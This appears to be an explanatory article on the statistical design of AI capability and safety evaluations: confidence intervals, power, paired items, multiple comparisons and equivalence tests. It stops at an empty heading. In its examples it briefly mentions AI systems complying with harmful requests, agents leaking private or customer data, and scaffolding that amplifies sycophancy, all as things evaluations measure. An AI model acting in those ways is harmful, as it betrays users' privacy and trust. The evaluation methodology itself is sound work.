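# Statistical design of AI capability and safety evaluations

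## An evaluation as an experiment

Developers, governments and researchers evaluate an AI system by giving it a set of tests and scoring what it does. A capability evaluation measures what the system can do, such as solving mathematics problems or finding bugs in software. A safety evaluation measures how it behaves, such as how often it complies with harmful requests. Both draw a general conclusion from a limited number of tests, and chance can affect the result in two ways. The evaluator could have chosen other tests, and the system could have answered the same tests differently on another attempt. Statistical design means planning how many tests to use, how often to repeat them, and how to interpret the result, so that the conclusion is not determined by chance.

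Other sciences have long planned their experiments this way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations of language models are experiments too, and that the people who run them had mostly ignored the literature on planning and analysing experiments. A review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*, supports his claim. It covered 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks, meaning sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cautions that the differences in the other articles are not all noise, but readers can't tell which ones are.

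### Eighty out of a hundred

An *item* is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation. A *repeated run* is one of several attempts by the same system at the same item. The *score* is the number assigned to an attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a system attempts 100 items once each and gets 80 right. Its *mean* score is 0.80, or 80%. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from that mean. Eighty scores lie 0.2 above it and twenty lie 0.8 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. (For scores of 0 and 1 this always equals p(1 − p), where p is the mean.)

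The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its target due to chance alone. For the mean of n independent scores, it is the square root of the variance divided by n, which here gives √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error to 2 points takes four times as many items, or 400.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, in this case from 72.2% to 87.8%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

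The recipe relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, where it usually makes the error bars too small. For a score of 80 out of 100, the recipe's interval is still close to the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, which runs from about 71.1% to 86.7%. The recipe is much less accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. If a system passes 20 items out of 20, its estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 20 items can't show that the true pass rate is exactly 100%.

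Suppose a second system gets 84 of 100 comparable items right, with a standard error of about 3.7 points. If the two systems answered separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 3.7²), or about 5.4 points. The interval for the 4-point lead then runs from −6.6 to +14.6, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Reporting a difference where none exists is a *false positive*, and missing a real difference is a *false negative*. Evaluators usually set the false positive rate at 5%. A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of items.

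### Three questions an evaluation may answer

People run evaluations to make decisions, and the decision determines what counts as a good design.

**Is system A better than system B?** A company asks this when choosing a model to deploy, and a research team asks it when testing whether a change in training helped. The answer depends on the difference between their scores, and the absolute scores hardly matter. Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a table of scores can mislead. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on the third is statistically distinguishable from zero. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on the coding benchmark and 2.7 on the multilingual one, but both intervals include zero. A good design tests both systems on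 the same items, so that neither gets an easier set by chance, and uses enough items to detect a difference worth acting on.

**Is a rate below a limit?** A developer or regulator asks this before a release. If the first system's 20 misses are safety failures and the acceptable failure rate is 25%, the observed rate of 20% is under the limit. But the interval for the failure rate runs from 12.2% to 27.8%, so a true rate above the limit is still quite plausible. The evaluator should assume that the system fails the requirement and pass it only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. Passing it because the data do not show the rate to be too high would put the burden of proof the wrong way round, since a small and sloppy test will almost never show that. With 400 items and the same 20% failure rate, the interval shrinks to 16.1%–23.9% and the system passes. This rule guards against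 *false certification*, which means passing a system whose true failure rate is above the acceptable limit.

When a single failure would be bad enough to force a fix, a security team asks whether it occurs at all. If a customer-service agent leaks one customer's records to another, one verified case answers the question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) makes a parallel point about successes. Nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the prior probability of success is close to zero, so a success carries a great deal of information. However, the most likely result is no success, from which the evaluator would learn very little.

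That changes the design, because random items are a poor way to find something rare. The team should instead look where failures seem likely and follow up whatever looks promising. The resulting count doesn't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use. If the team finds no failure, the value of that result depends on how good the search was. Wang adds that the usual statistical standards apply again after the first surprise, so a team that wants to compare two systems by their rare successes needs many items, as it did for the first question.

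A single evaluation rarely serves all three purposes well. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that authors state the intended interpretation, the population, how they administer the test, and the decision it will inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability. Of these terms, "population" causes the most difficulty.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. "The accuracy of the system" is too vague to be an estimand. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) treats the aim of a language-model benchmark as measuring how well a model performs on tasks *similar* to those in the benchmark. However, the reported result is usually an average over the benchmark's own tasks.

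The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) gives the two readings separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is the expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of items. *Generalized accuracy* is the expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

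Let pᵢ be the probability that the system gets item i right on one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Defining generalized accuracy requires an assumption about where the items came from. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses a two-stage model in which each pᵢ is drawn from an unknown distribution, and the system then gets item i right with probability pᵢ. Generalized accuracy is the mean of that distribution, μ.

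The average score is the natural estimate of both estimands, but its uncertainty differs between them. In an example from Wang, two models each answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, so rerunning them changes nothing. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, so B certainly has the higher benchmark accuracy on those 100 questions. But across other sets of 100 questions of the same kind, the number that A gets right would vary with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is very weak evidence that B has the higher generalized accuracy.

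Real systems usually fall between full determinism and pure chance. Go back to the 100 items with a mean of 80%, and suppose the system always solves 60 of them and solves each of the other 40 half the time. The total variance of 0.16 then splits into 0.10 from the system's inconsistency on individual items and 0.06 from differences between items. Only the inconsistency blurs benchmark accuracy, since the items stay put. Generalized accuracy suffers from both. Repeated runs average away the inconsistency and can do nothing about the differences between items. If the observed score stays at 80%, the 95% intervals come out like this:

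| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% ± 6.2 points | 80% ± 7.8 points |
| 10 | 80% ± 2.0 points | 80% ± 5.2 points |
| 100 | 80% ± 0.6 points | 80% ± 4.8 points |

With enough runs, the first interval shrinks towards zero, while the second stays near 4.8 points unless the evaluator adds items. One run per item, as in the top row, gives 80 successes and 20 failures whether the system is consistent or erratic, so an evaluator needs repeated runs to compute the narrower interval.

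Confusing the two intervals has already caused a dispute. Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line interface, bases its confidence intervals on the variation between runs. Wang calls this incorrect because it ignores the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang considers the fixed-set reading appropriate only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. NIST AI 800-3 instead lets evaluators choose either reading, but requires them to declare their choice. On that view, the Terminal-Bench intervals are fine as statements about those tasks but wrong when read as statements about command-line work in general, which is surely how most people read a leaderboard.

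Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares three ways of computing the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The shortcut is valid for generalized accuracy, where more runs per item improve precision. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as in the true-or-false example.

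The third method, a *generalized linear mixed model*, narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further. In its simplest form, such a model assigns each system an ability and each item a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution with a specified shape, often a bell curve.

The fitted model also describes the items. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They answered each question more consistently on word problems about small tables than on judging formal arguments, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Repeated runs should therefore help more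 with the formal arguments, and new items should help more with the tables.

These gains depend on extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims them only when the statistical model is well specified. Unlike the shortcut, the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. The assumptions matter more when there are fewer data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) promotes a related Bayesian framework, HiBayES, for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and at that size it would be wise to check how much the results change under different assumptions.

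### Items from no defined population

Every interval for generalized accuracy, with or without a mixed model, depends on the assumption that the items are something like a random sample from a population. Miller acknowledges this and describes his "super-population" of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

Suppose a benchmark's authors wrote 100 items they considered good tests of reasoning, without a list of possible reasoning problems or any random sampling. Such benchmarks are common. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed contained new handcrafted items, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. What population does the wider interval refer to in this case?

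The argument in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) implies that a standard error refers to no real population when an evaluation's items were not randomly sampled. Writing about research on crime and punishment, Berk and Freedman object that the supposed population is defined in a circle, as whatever the sample would be a random sample of. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Treating the sample as random can also make the standard error too small. In one of their simulations, 17 cases out of 100 end in a citation, and each outcome depends on the one before. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. Evaluation items written by the same few people could easily depend on each other too, through shared habits and favourite tricks. Hirschauer, Grüner and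 colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, similarly conclude that researchers who have a non-random sample and cannot correct for the way it arose should describe their data and leave out standard errors and significance tests.

An evaluator can treat the items as the whole population, but benchmark accuracy is then the only estimand. Berk and Freedman discuss this option using the example of a shelter for abused women. Someone planning services for the current residents can count how many want a restraining order and needs no statistical inference, but can't use that count to draw conclusions about future residents or other shelters.

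AI evaluation has one advantage over the shelter example. An AI system generates its answers by a random process, and an evaluator can rerun it on the same item without it remembering the last attempt. The interval for benchmark accuracy is therefore based on a real random process, even when the items were not sampled from a defined population.

Sterba (2009) notes that psychology's methods textbooks disagree about whether non-random samples can ever support formal inference. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends an old idea, that a deliberately chosen sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, but it is hard to know which features are relevant. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it would not predict performance on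 larger numbers, where language models struggle. Someone who carefully balanced topics and difficulty could still miss this. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results, which suggests that human judgement is an unreliable guide to balance here.

So the objection mostly holds for the handcrafted benchmark. Researchers can report an interval for accuracy on the benchmark itself without pretending that its items were drawn at random. They can also report the wider interval if they label it as conditional, showing how much the score would vary if the items were random draws. The wider interval is useful as a rough minimum for the uncertainty, though not a strict one, since deliberately balanced items can vary less than random draws. Any further claim about reasoning in general has to rest on an argument about what the items contain.

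How much it matters that the test items were handpicked depends on the decision. If a security team has found and verified a failure, that failure exists regardless of how the items were chosen. A comparison between A and B holds for the 100 items but may not carry over to other work. The problem is most serious when setting a limit on a failure rate, because a regulator cares about failures in future use, and 100 handpicked items cannot certify a rate for requests that nobody sampled.

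## The smallest difference a test can detect

The comparison of 80 correct answers with 84 was inconclusive. The two systems may be equally good, or one may be better and the test too small to show it. An evaluator can work out in advance how likely a test is to miss a real difference.

A test's power depends on the size of the true effect. Detecting an effect here means getting a *significant* result, one whose 95% interval excludes zero. If two systems' true pass rates are 80% and 83%, and each system gets its own 100 items, the chance of a significant result is about 8%. If the true rates are 80% and 93%, the chance is about 80%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a chosen power, usually 80%, so for this design it is about 13 points. Evaluators can therefore work out before running this test that it will very probably fail to distinguish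 80% from 83%.

### From a standard error to a number of items

Let δ be the true difference between two systems, n the number of items each attempts, and v the variance that one item contributes to the measured difference. The standard error of the difference is √(v/n).

With a 5% false positive rate, the test reports a difference when the observed value lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed values follow a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the threshold, which puts δ at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

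δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(v/n)

This is the formula for the minimum detectable effect. Solving it for n gives the sample size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

The false positive rate sets the 1.96, and the power sets the 0.84. An evaluator who wants 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and needs about a third more items. Halving δ quadruples the required n, just as halving the standard error does.

Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish 80% from 83% and gives each system a separate set of items. The variances of the two systems add, so v = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.301. The squared bracket is 7.85 and δ² is 0.0009, so n is about 2,630 items per system, or 5,260 in total.

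### Why shared items help

Suppose instead that both systems answer the same items and disagree on 15% of them. The better system alone is right on 9% of the items and the other alone on 6%, which gives the 3-point lead. The difference in their scores is therefore +1 on 9% of the items, −1 on 6% and 0 on the remaining 85%. Its average square is 0.15 and its mean is 0.03, so v = 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149. The formula now gives about 1,300 items, a quarter of the 5,260 that the evaluator would otherwise have to write. The number of answers falls only by half, because both systems answer every item.

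When both systems answer the same items, neither can score higher by drawing an easier set. A question that both get wrong lowers their scores equally and doesn't affect the difference. In general, v is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the systems succeed and fail on the same items. Disagreement on 15% of items corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. If their successes were unrelated, the systems would disagree on about 30% of items, and sharing items would not improve precision. Sharing could reduce precision if each system tended to fail where the other succeeded, but that is unusual for language models.

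These are the smallest differences, in percentage points, that a test can detect with 80% power when the weaker system scores 80%:

| Items per system | Separate items | Shared items, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| 400 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 2,630 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The right-hand column depends on the disagreement rate, which the evaluator has to guess before running the test. If the systems disagree on 10% of items, 860 shared items are enough to detect the 3-point difference, but if they disagree on 20%, the test needs 1,740. Earlier results can help with the guess. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The rate at which two models agreed on the public validation items predicted their agreement on the test items,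 with a correlation of 0.99. A small pilot is less dependable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it can understate the variance, which makes a design that is too weak look adequate.

An evaluator who runs both systems on the same items loses the advantage of pairing if the analysis combines their separate standard errors. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, compares the number of items that only one system solved with the number that only the other solved. It leaves out the items on which they agree. Readers can do a paired analysis only if they have results for each item, so Miller asks developers to publish paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation between the systems' scores.

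### Miller's framework

The habit of planning language-model evaluations this way goes back largely to Miller's paper, which took the sample-size formula from experimental economics and split the variance into parts that an evaluator can influence separately:

v = ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B

Here ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two systems' true success probabilities. The terms σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances of each system's answers to the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. The formula treats the items as random draws, so it concerns generalized accuracy. (If the items come in related groups, all the variances need clustered versions, which Miller also gives.)

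In his example, ω² is 1/9, both σ² terms are 1/6, and the benchmark has about 200 questions. With one answer per question, v is 0.444 and the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question cut the σ² terms to a tenth, which lowers v to 0.144 and the detectable effect to 7.5 points. Further answers would help little because they don't reduce ω², and even an unlimited number would leave the detectable effect at 6.6 points. The extra answers make the measurement more precise, but, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes when it repeats the example, they don't make the model or the questions more accurate.

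Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when ω² is 1/9 and the answers add no noise, and he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The derivation contains an error. He assumes that both systems' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but under those assumptions his formula gives an ω² of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. An ω² of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. The error hardly affects his advice, because the inputs were invented and the example above required 1,300 items to detect the same difference with ordinary pass-or-fail scoring. A thousand questions is a reasonable order of magnitude for detecting a 3-point difference, but far too few for detecting a 1-point difference.

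### How often comparisons fall short

In 2020, before today's language models, Card and colleagues applied power analysis to GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. They compared each task's minimum detectable effect with the improvements that papers claimed on it. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the smallest gain over the best model that 1,725 items could detect was 1.62 points, while the average claimed gain was 0.63. Larger tasks could detect smaller gains, and for MNLI, with about 9,800 items in each of its two versions, the minimum was below the gains that papers typically reported. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of all the claimed improvements came from adequately powered comparisons. This figure is rough because they had to use other models' results to predict how often the compared models agreed.

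In their survey of human ratings, the most common design at a major 2019 conference had three people rate 100 items. Under typical conditions, that design could reliably detect only differences of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Benchmarks have grown since then, but the top models' scores have also moved closer together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the same targets, 5% false positives and 80% power, to public leaderboards. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise rankings did not meet them. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbours remained unresolved. A test of that size is only just large enough to detect a 1-point gap at 15% disagreement, which requires about 11,800 shared items. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026)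 also found most adjacent margins unresolved on the boards it audited, even before allowing for developers who submit only their best candidate. These counts are not comparable with the 46% for published claims, because leaderboards rank models by score and neighbours therefore tend to be close.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) drew a random sample of recent papers and found 227 that compared systems using a language model as the judge. It concludes that the field reports differences much smaller than its tests can resolve. The direct evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because only 17 of the 60 numerical improvements it could extract were on MT-Bench, the one benchmark whose resolution it had measured.

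Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, studied systems that answer questions about long videos by showing a model a few selected frames. Papers in this area often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. With 200 questions, Lin's comparisons had minimum detectable effects of 8.3 to 10.4 points, which by the formula above correspond to disagreement on roughly 18% to 28% of items. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from a full set of 900, and 35.8% of them reversed the direction of the full set's result. A reversed subset was not necessarily wrong, because no method of choosing frames significantly beat evenly spaced ones even on the full set.

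### What low power does to significant results

People usually think of low power as a risk of missing real effects. It also distorts the effects that a test does find.

Testing the earlier systems, with true pass rates of 80% and 83%, on only 207 shared items gives a standard error of 2.7 points and 20% power. A significant result requires an observed lead of more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.3 points, but the true lead is only 3 points. So any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.75 times the true lead, and on average it is about 2.25 times the true lead. This happens even when nobody cheats, because only samples that overstate the lead can pass the threshold. At 80% power, such estimates average about 1.1 times the true lead.

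Card and colleagues, using terms from Gelman and Carlin (2014), call this a *Type M* (magnitude) error. A *Type S* error is a significant result with the wrong sign. Sign errors are rare at 20% power but become common as the true effect shrinks. If the true lead were 1 point on those 207 items, about 15% of significant results would favour the worse system.

A significant result is weaker evidence of a real gain when it comes from a small test. Suppose half the changes a research team tries produce a real 3-point gain and the other half do nothing. With 80% power, about 6% of the team's significant results are false positives. With 20% power, the share rises to 20%, because the false positive rate stays the same while the team detects fewer of the real gains. If the team publishes only its significant results, readers see the false positives together with inflated estimates of the real gains.

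Lin's data show a similar pattern. One combination of methods led by 6.5 points on the 200 questions used during development, but by 1.7 points on all 900. Three of the four differences were larger on the small set, up to 3.8 times as large, and one changed sign. Chance may not be the only reason, since Lin had used those 200 questions to write instructions for part of the system. An evaluator who finds a large gain on a small benchmark should repeat the comparison on fresh items and report the second estimate, which was not selected for being large.

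### Ten comparisons instead of one

A 5% false positive rate applies to one comparison. If a team makes ten independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, here from 5% to 0.5% each. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. With 2.81 in the sample-size formula, the team needs 1.7 times as many shared items, about 2,200 instead of 1,300. If it stays with 1,300, its power to detect each 3-point difference falls from 80% to 50%.

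Further comparisons increase the required sample slowly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models in all 666 possible pairs. With 100 observations, correcting for that many comparisons raised its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take about three times the sample. The paper used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which applies the full Bonferroni correction to the smallest *p-value* and a slightly weaker one to each successive p-value. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never detects fewer differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

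*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applied this correction in a safety evaluation that searched for biases models act on without mentioning them. It typically tested 30 to 190 concepts per model and corrected for that number. It found 52 biases, averaging 3.4 points. For 17 of them, the uncorrected 95% interval includes zero, even though they had passed a stricter test. This is probably because the paper planned its sample for McNemar's test, which is for paired data, but calculated its intervals with a method usually meant for separate samples.

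Whether a team must correct for multiple comparisons depends on what it claims. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) did not correct its six individual model comparisons because its main hypothesis was a single pooled test and the rest was exploratory. That is a fair defence if the authors chose the main hypothesis before seeing the data. The paper also argues that five of the six models moved in the same direction, and that this is stronger evidence than any single comparison. This evidence isn't very strong, because six tosses of a fair coin give five or more heads 11% of the time.

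### When the bell curve fails

The arithmetic so far relies on the assumption that the observed difference follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested that assumption by simulation. They drew true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated thousands of evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, a proportion called the interval's *coverage*. The usual 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5% with 100 items, and lower coverage with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores many times, also had coverage below 95%.

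The paper calls this a "fairly catastrophic failure". That seems too strong for 100 items, where the error rate is 7.5% instead of the 5% the evaluator expected, but it is a fair description of very small tests.

They prefer a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every pass rate as equally plausible and then updates on the results. After S successes in n items, the pass rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For the system that passed 20 items out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, whereas the usual formula gave an interval of zero width. The same method can compare two systems by giving the probability that A is better than B, which is what people want to know.

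For shared items, Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate version that also estimates the correlation between the systems. In their main simulations, the non-Bayesian methods' coverage was much too low when there were few items. In the appendix, however, the ordinary paired interval performed about as well as the Bayesian one when the two systems were equally good, and the Bayesian interval did better as the gap between them grew. The equal case is the one that matters for the false positive rate, because a false positive can only occur when there is no difference. The ordinary paired method therefore seems adequate for testing whether two close systems differ at all, but less so for estimating the size of a large difference.

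Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in general how many items that requires. They also argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large samples. This seems right for a single pass rate.

Evaluators can also get good intervals without Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues themselves found that the Wilson interval does well for a single pass rate. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%, almost the same as their Bayesian interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that attempt each task only a few times, and claims coverage close to 95% with as few as three runs. That claim is too generous, because if an agent truly succeeds 95% of the time, the interval from three runs contains the true rate only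 when all three succeed, which happens 86% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89% with 11 observations, but was usually within 2.5 points of the target. The paper favors the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shares the concern about small samples and also warns against the bootstrap, but he reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is likely because the method draws 10,000 guesses at the pass rates and weights each by how well it explains the data, and fewer of those guesses fit well as the number of items grows. Drawing more guesses would presumably help, but the published version works best for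 small tests, which it was written for.

Planning depends mainly on the expected number of disagreements. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 shared items, 10% disagreement and a true lead of 2 points, so the result depends on about 50 items. The formula gives a power of 29%, and their simulation gives 25%. With fewer than about 50 disagreements, it is better to simulate. An evaluator can generate thousands of artificial evaluations with the assumed lead and disagreement rate, run the planned test on each, and count the significant results, all within minutes on a laptop.

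### Choosing the difference worth detecting

The formula requires a value for δ, which statistics cannot supply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that a team must separate statistical importance from engineering importance when it designs the test. With enough items, a lead of 0.2 points becomes statistically significant but may still be too small to justify switching models. The person who will act on the result should therefore specify how large a difference would change the decision.

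Card and colleagues estimated δ from the improvements that earlier papers had achieved. An evaluator can use this estimate of the likely gain to decide whether to run a test at all. If typical gains are 0.6 points and the benchmark can detect only gains of 1.6 points or more, the money is better spent on a larger benchmark. But a typical gain may be smaller or larger than the smallest gain worth having.

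The choice of δ in a safety evaluation also involves a conflict of interest, because a small test makes it easy for a developer to report "no significant increase" in a harmful behaviour. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents leak private information, makes this harder by stating what differences it could detect. Its main comparison, with 117 cases, could detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points in the leakage rate, and a smaller study with 50 cases could detect one of 17.2 points. It treats comparisons between types of failure, some with as few as 18 cases, as purely descriptive. If a 5-point rise in leaks would be unacceptable, a null result from either test is not reassuring. A regulator, or someone else accountable for the harm, should therefore set δ before the developer runs the test. Even then, a null result would not show that there is no difference,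 which requires a different kind of test.

Some papers calculate power after the experiment, using the observed difference as δ. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for its main result, and *Capable but Careless* adds a table of retrospective power to its useful table of detectable effects. These numbers only restate the p-value. In the comparison of 80 with 84 correct answers, the observed lead was 0.74 standard errors, which gives a power of 11%. That low power doesn't explain why the result was not significant, because it is calculated from the same lead as the p-value. An observed difference exactly on the threshold always gives a power of 50%, since half of a bell curve lies above its centre. Every non-significant result therefore has a power below 50% and every clearly significant one a power above it,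 whatever the true difference is. Card and colleagues allow an exception when the test set is the whole population of interest and the observed effect is the true one, but in that case no test is needed.

After running a test, an evaluator can still learn about its power by using the observed variance but not the observed difference. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in the stored memory of language models, found no significant effect in 172 cases. Multiplying its standard errors by 2.8 gave a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033, while the observed effect was 0.009. The paper rightly concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. It also estimates that a conclusive study would need 10 to 15 times as many cases, but this assumes the true effect is 0.009, and the observed effect could be mostly noise in a test with so little power.

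## Showing that an effect is absent

Suppose a retrained model complies with harmful requests 3 percentage points more often than the old version. If both versions are given the same 200 prompts and behave differently on 15% of them, a test will miss that rise about four times out of five. Missing it can get the model approved, whereas in most research a missed effect means the researchers lose a finding.

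*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that compressing a model leaves its performance almost unchanged. It distinguishes detection, which looks for evidence of a difference, from certification, which requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a limit declared in advance. A test too small to detect anything can't provide the evidence needed for certification.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

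The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test assumes until the data contradict it. In an ordinary comparison, the null hypothesis is that the two systems are equal. In an *equivalence test*, it is that they differ in either direction by at least a *margin* m, chosen so that any smaller difference would not matter. A *non-inferiority test* covers only one direction, and its null hypothesis is that the new system is worse by at least m. This is usually the right test for a claim of "no added danger", because that claim still holds if the new system is safer.

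The standard equivalence test is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. The evaluator tests whether the true difference is above −m and, separately, whether it is below +m. Each test allows a 5% false positive rate, so the observed difference must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit (not 1.96, because each test is one-sided). The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

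In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval instead, which is stricter and lowers the false positive rate to 2.5%.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used TOST with a margin of 2 points to check whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and turns its output into actions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the ReAct scaffold lowered the score by 0.21 points, with a 90% interval from −0.72 to +0.31. This interval is within the margin, so ReAct passed. A scaffold with several cooperating agents lowered the score by 7.55 points and failed. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed, though a failure can also mean that the interval was too wide to be conclusive. ReAct's overall effect was both statistically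 significant and equivalent within 2 points, which is possible because a large test can show that an effect is real but too small to matter.

### The number of items

If the systems are truly equal, the sample size for an equivalence test with 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × v / m²

where v is the variance per item, as before. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the earlier formula because the observed difference can now stray too far on either side, which leaves a 10% chance of failure for each. With shared items, 15% disagreement and no true difference, v is 0.15. A margin of 3 points then requires 8.56 × 0.15 / 0.0009, or about 1,430 items. The systems pass if the observed difference is below about 1.3 points in either direction. With fewer than about 450 items, the 90% interval is wider than the 6 points between the two limits, so the systems can't pass whatever their scores.

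A non-inferiority test has only one limit, so 0.84 applies again and 1,030 items are enough, which is no more than an ordinary test needs to detect a 3-point difference. But this calculation assumes that the new system is no worse at all. If it is worse by δ, the test has to distinguish δ from m, and (m − δ)² replaces m² in the formula. A true rise of 1 point increases the requirement to about 2,300 items, and a rise of 2 points to about 9,200, so a developer needs a very large test to certify a system that is close to the limit.

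### Choosing the margin

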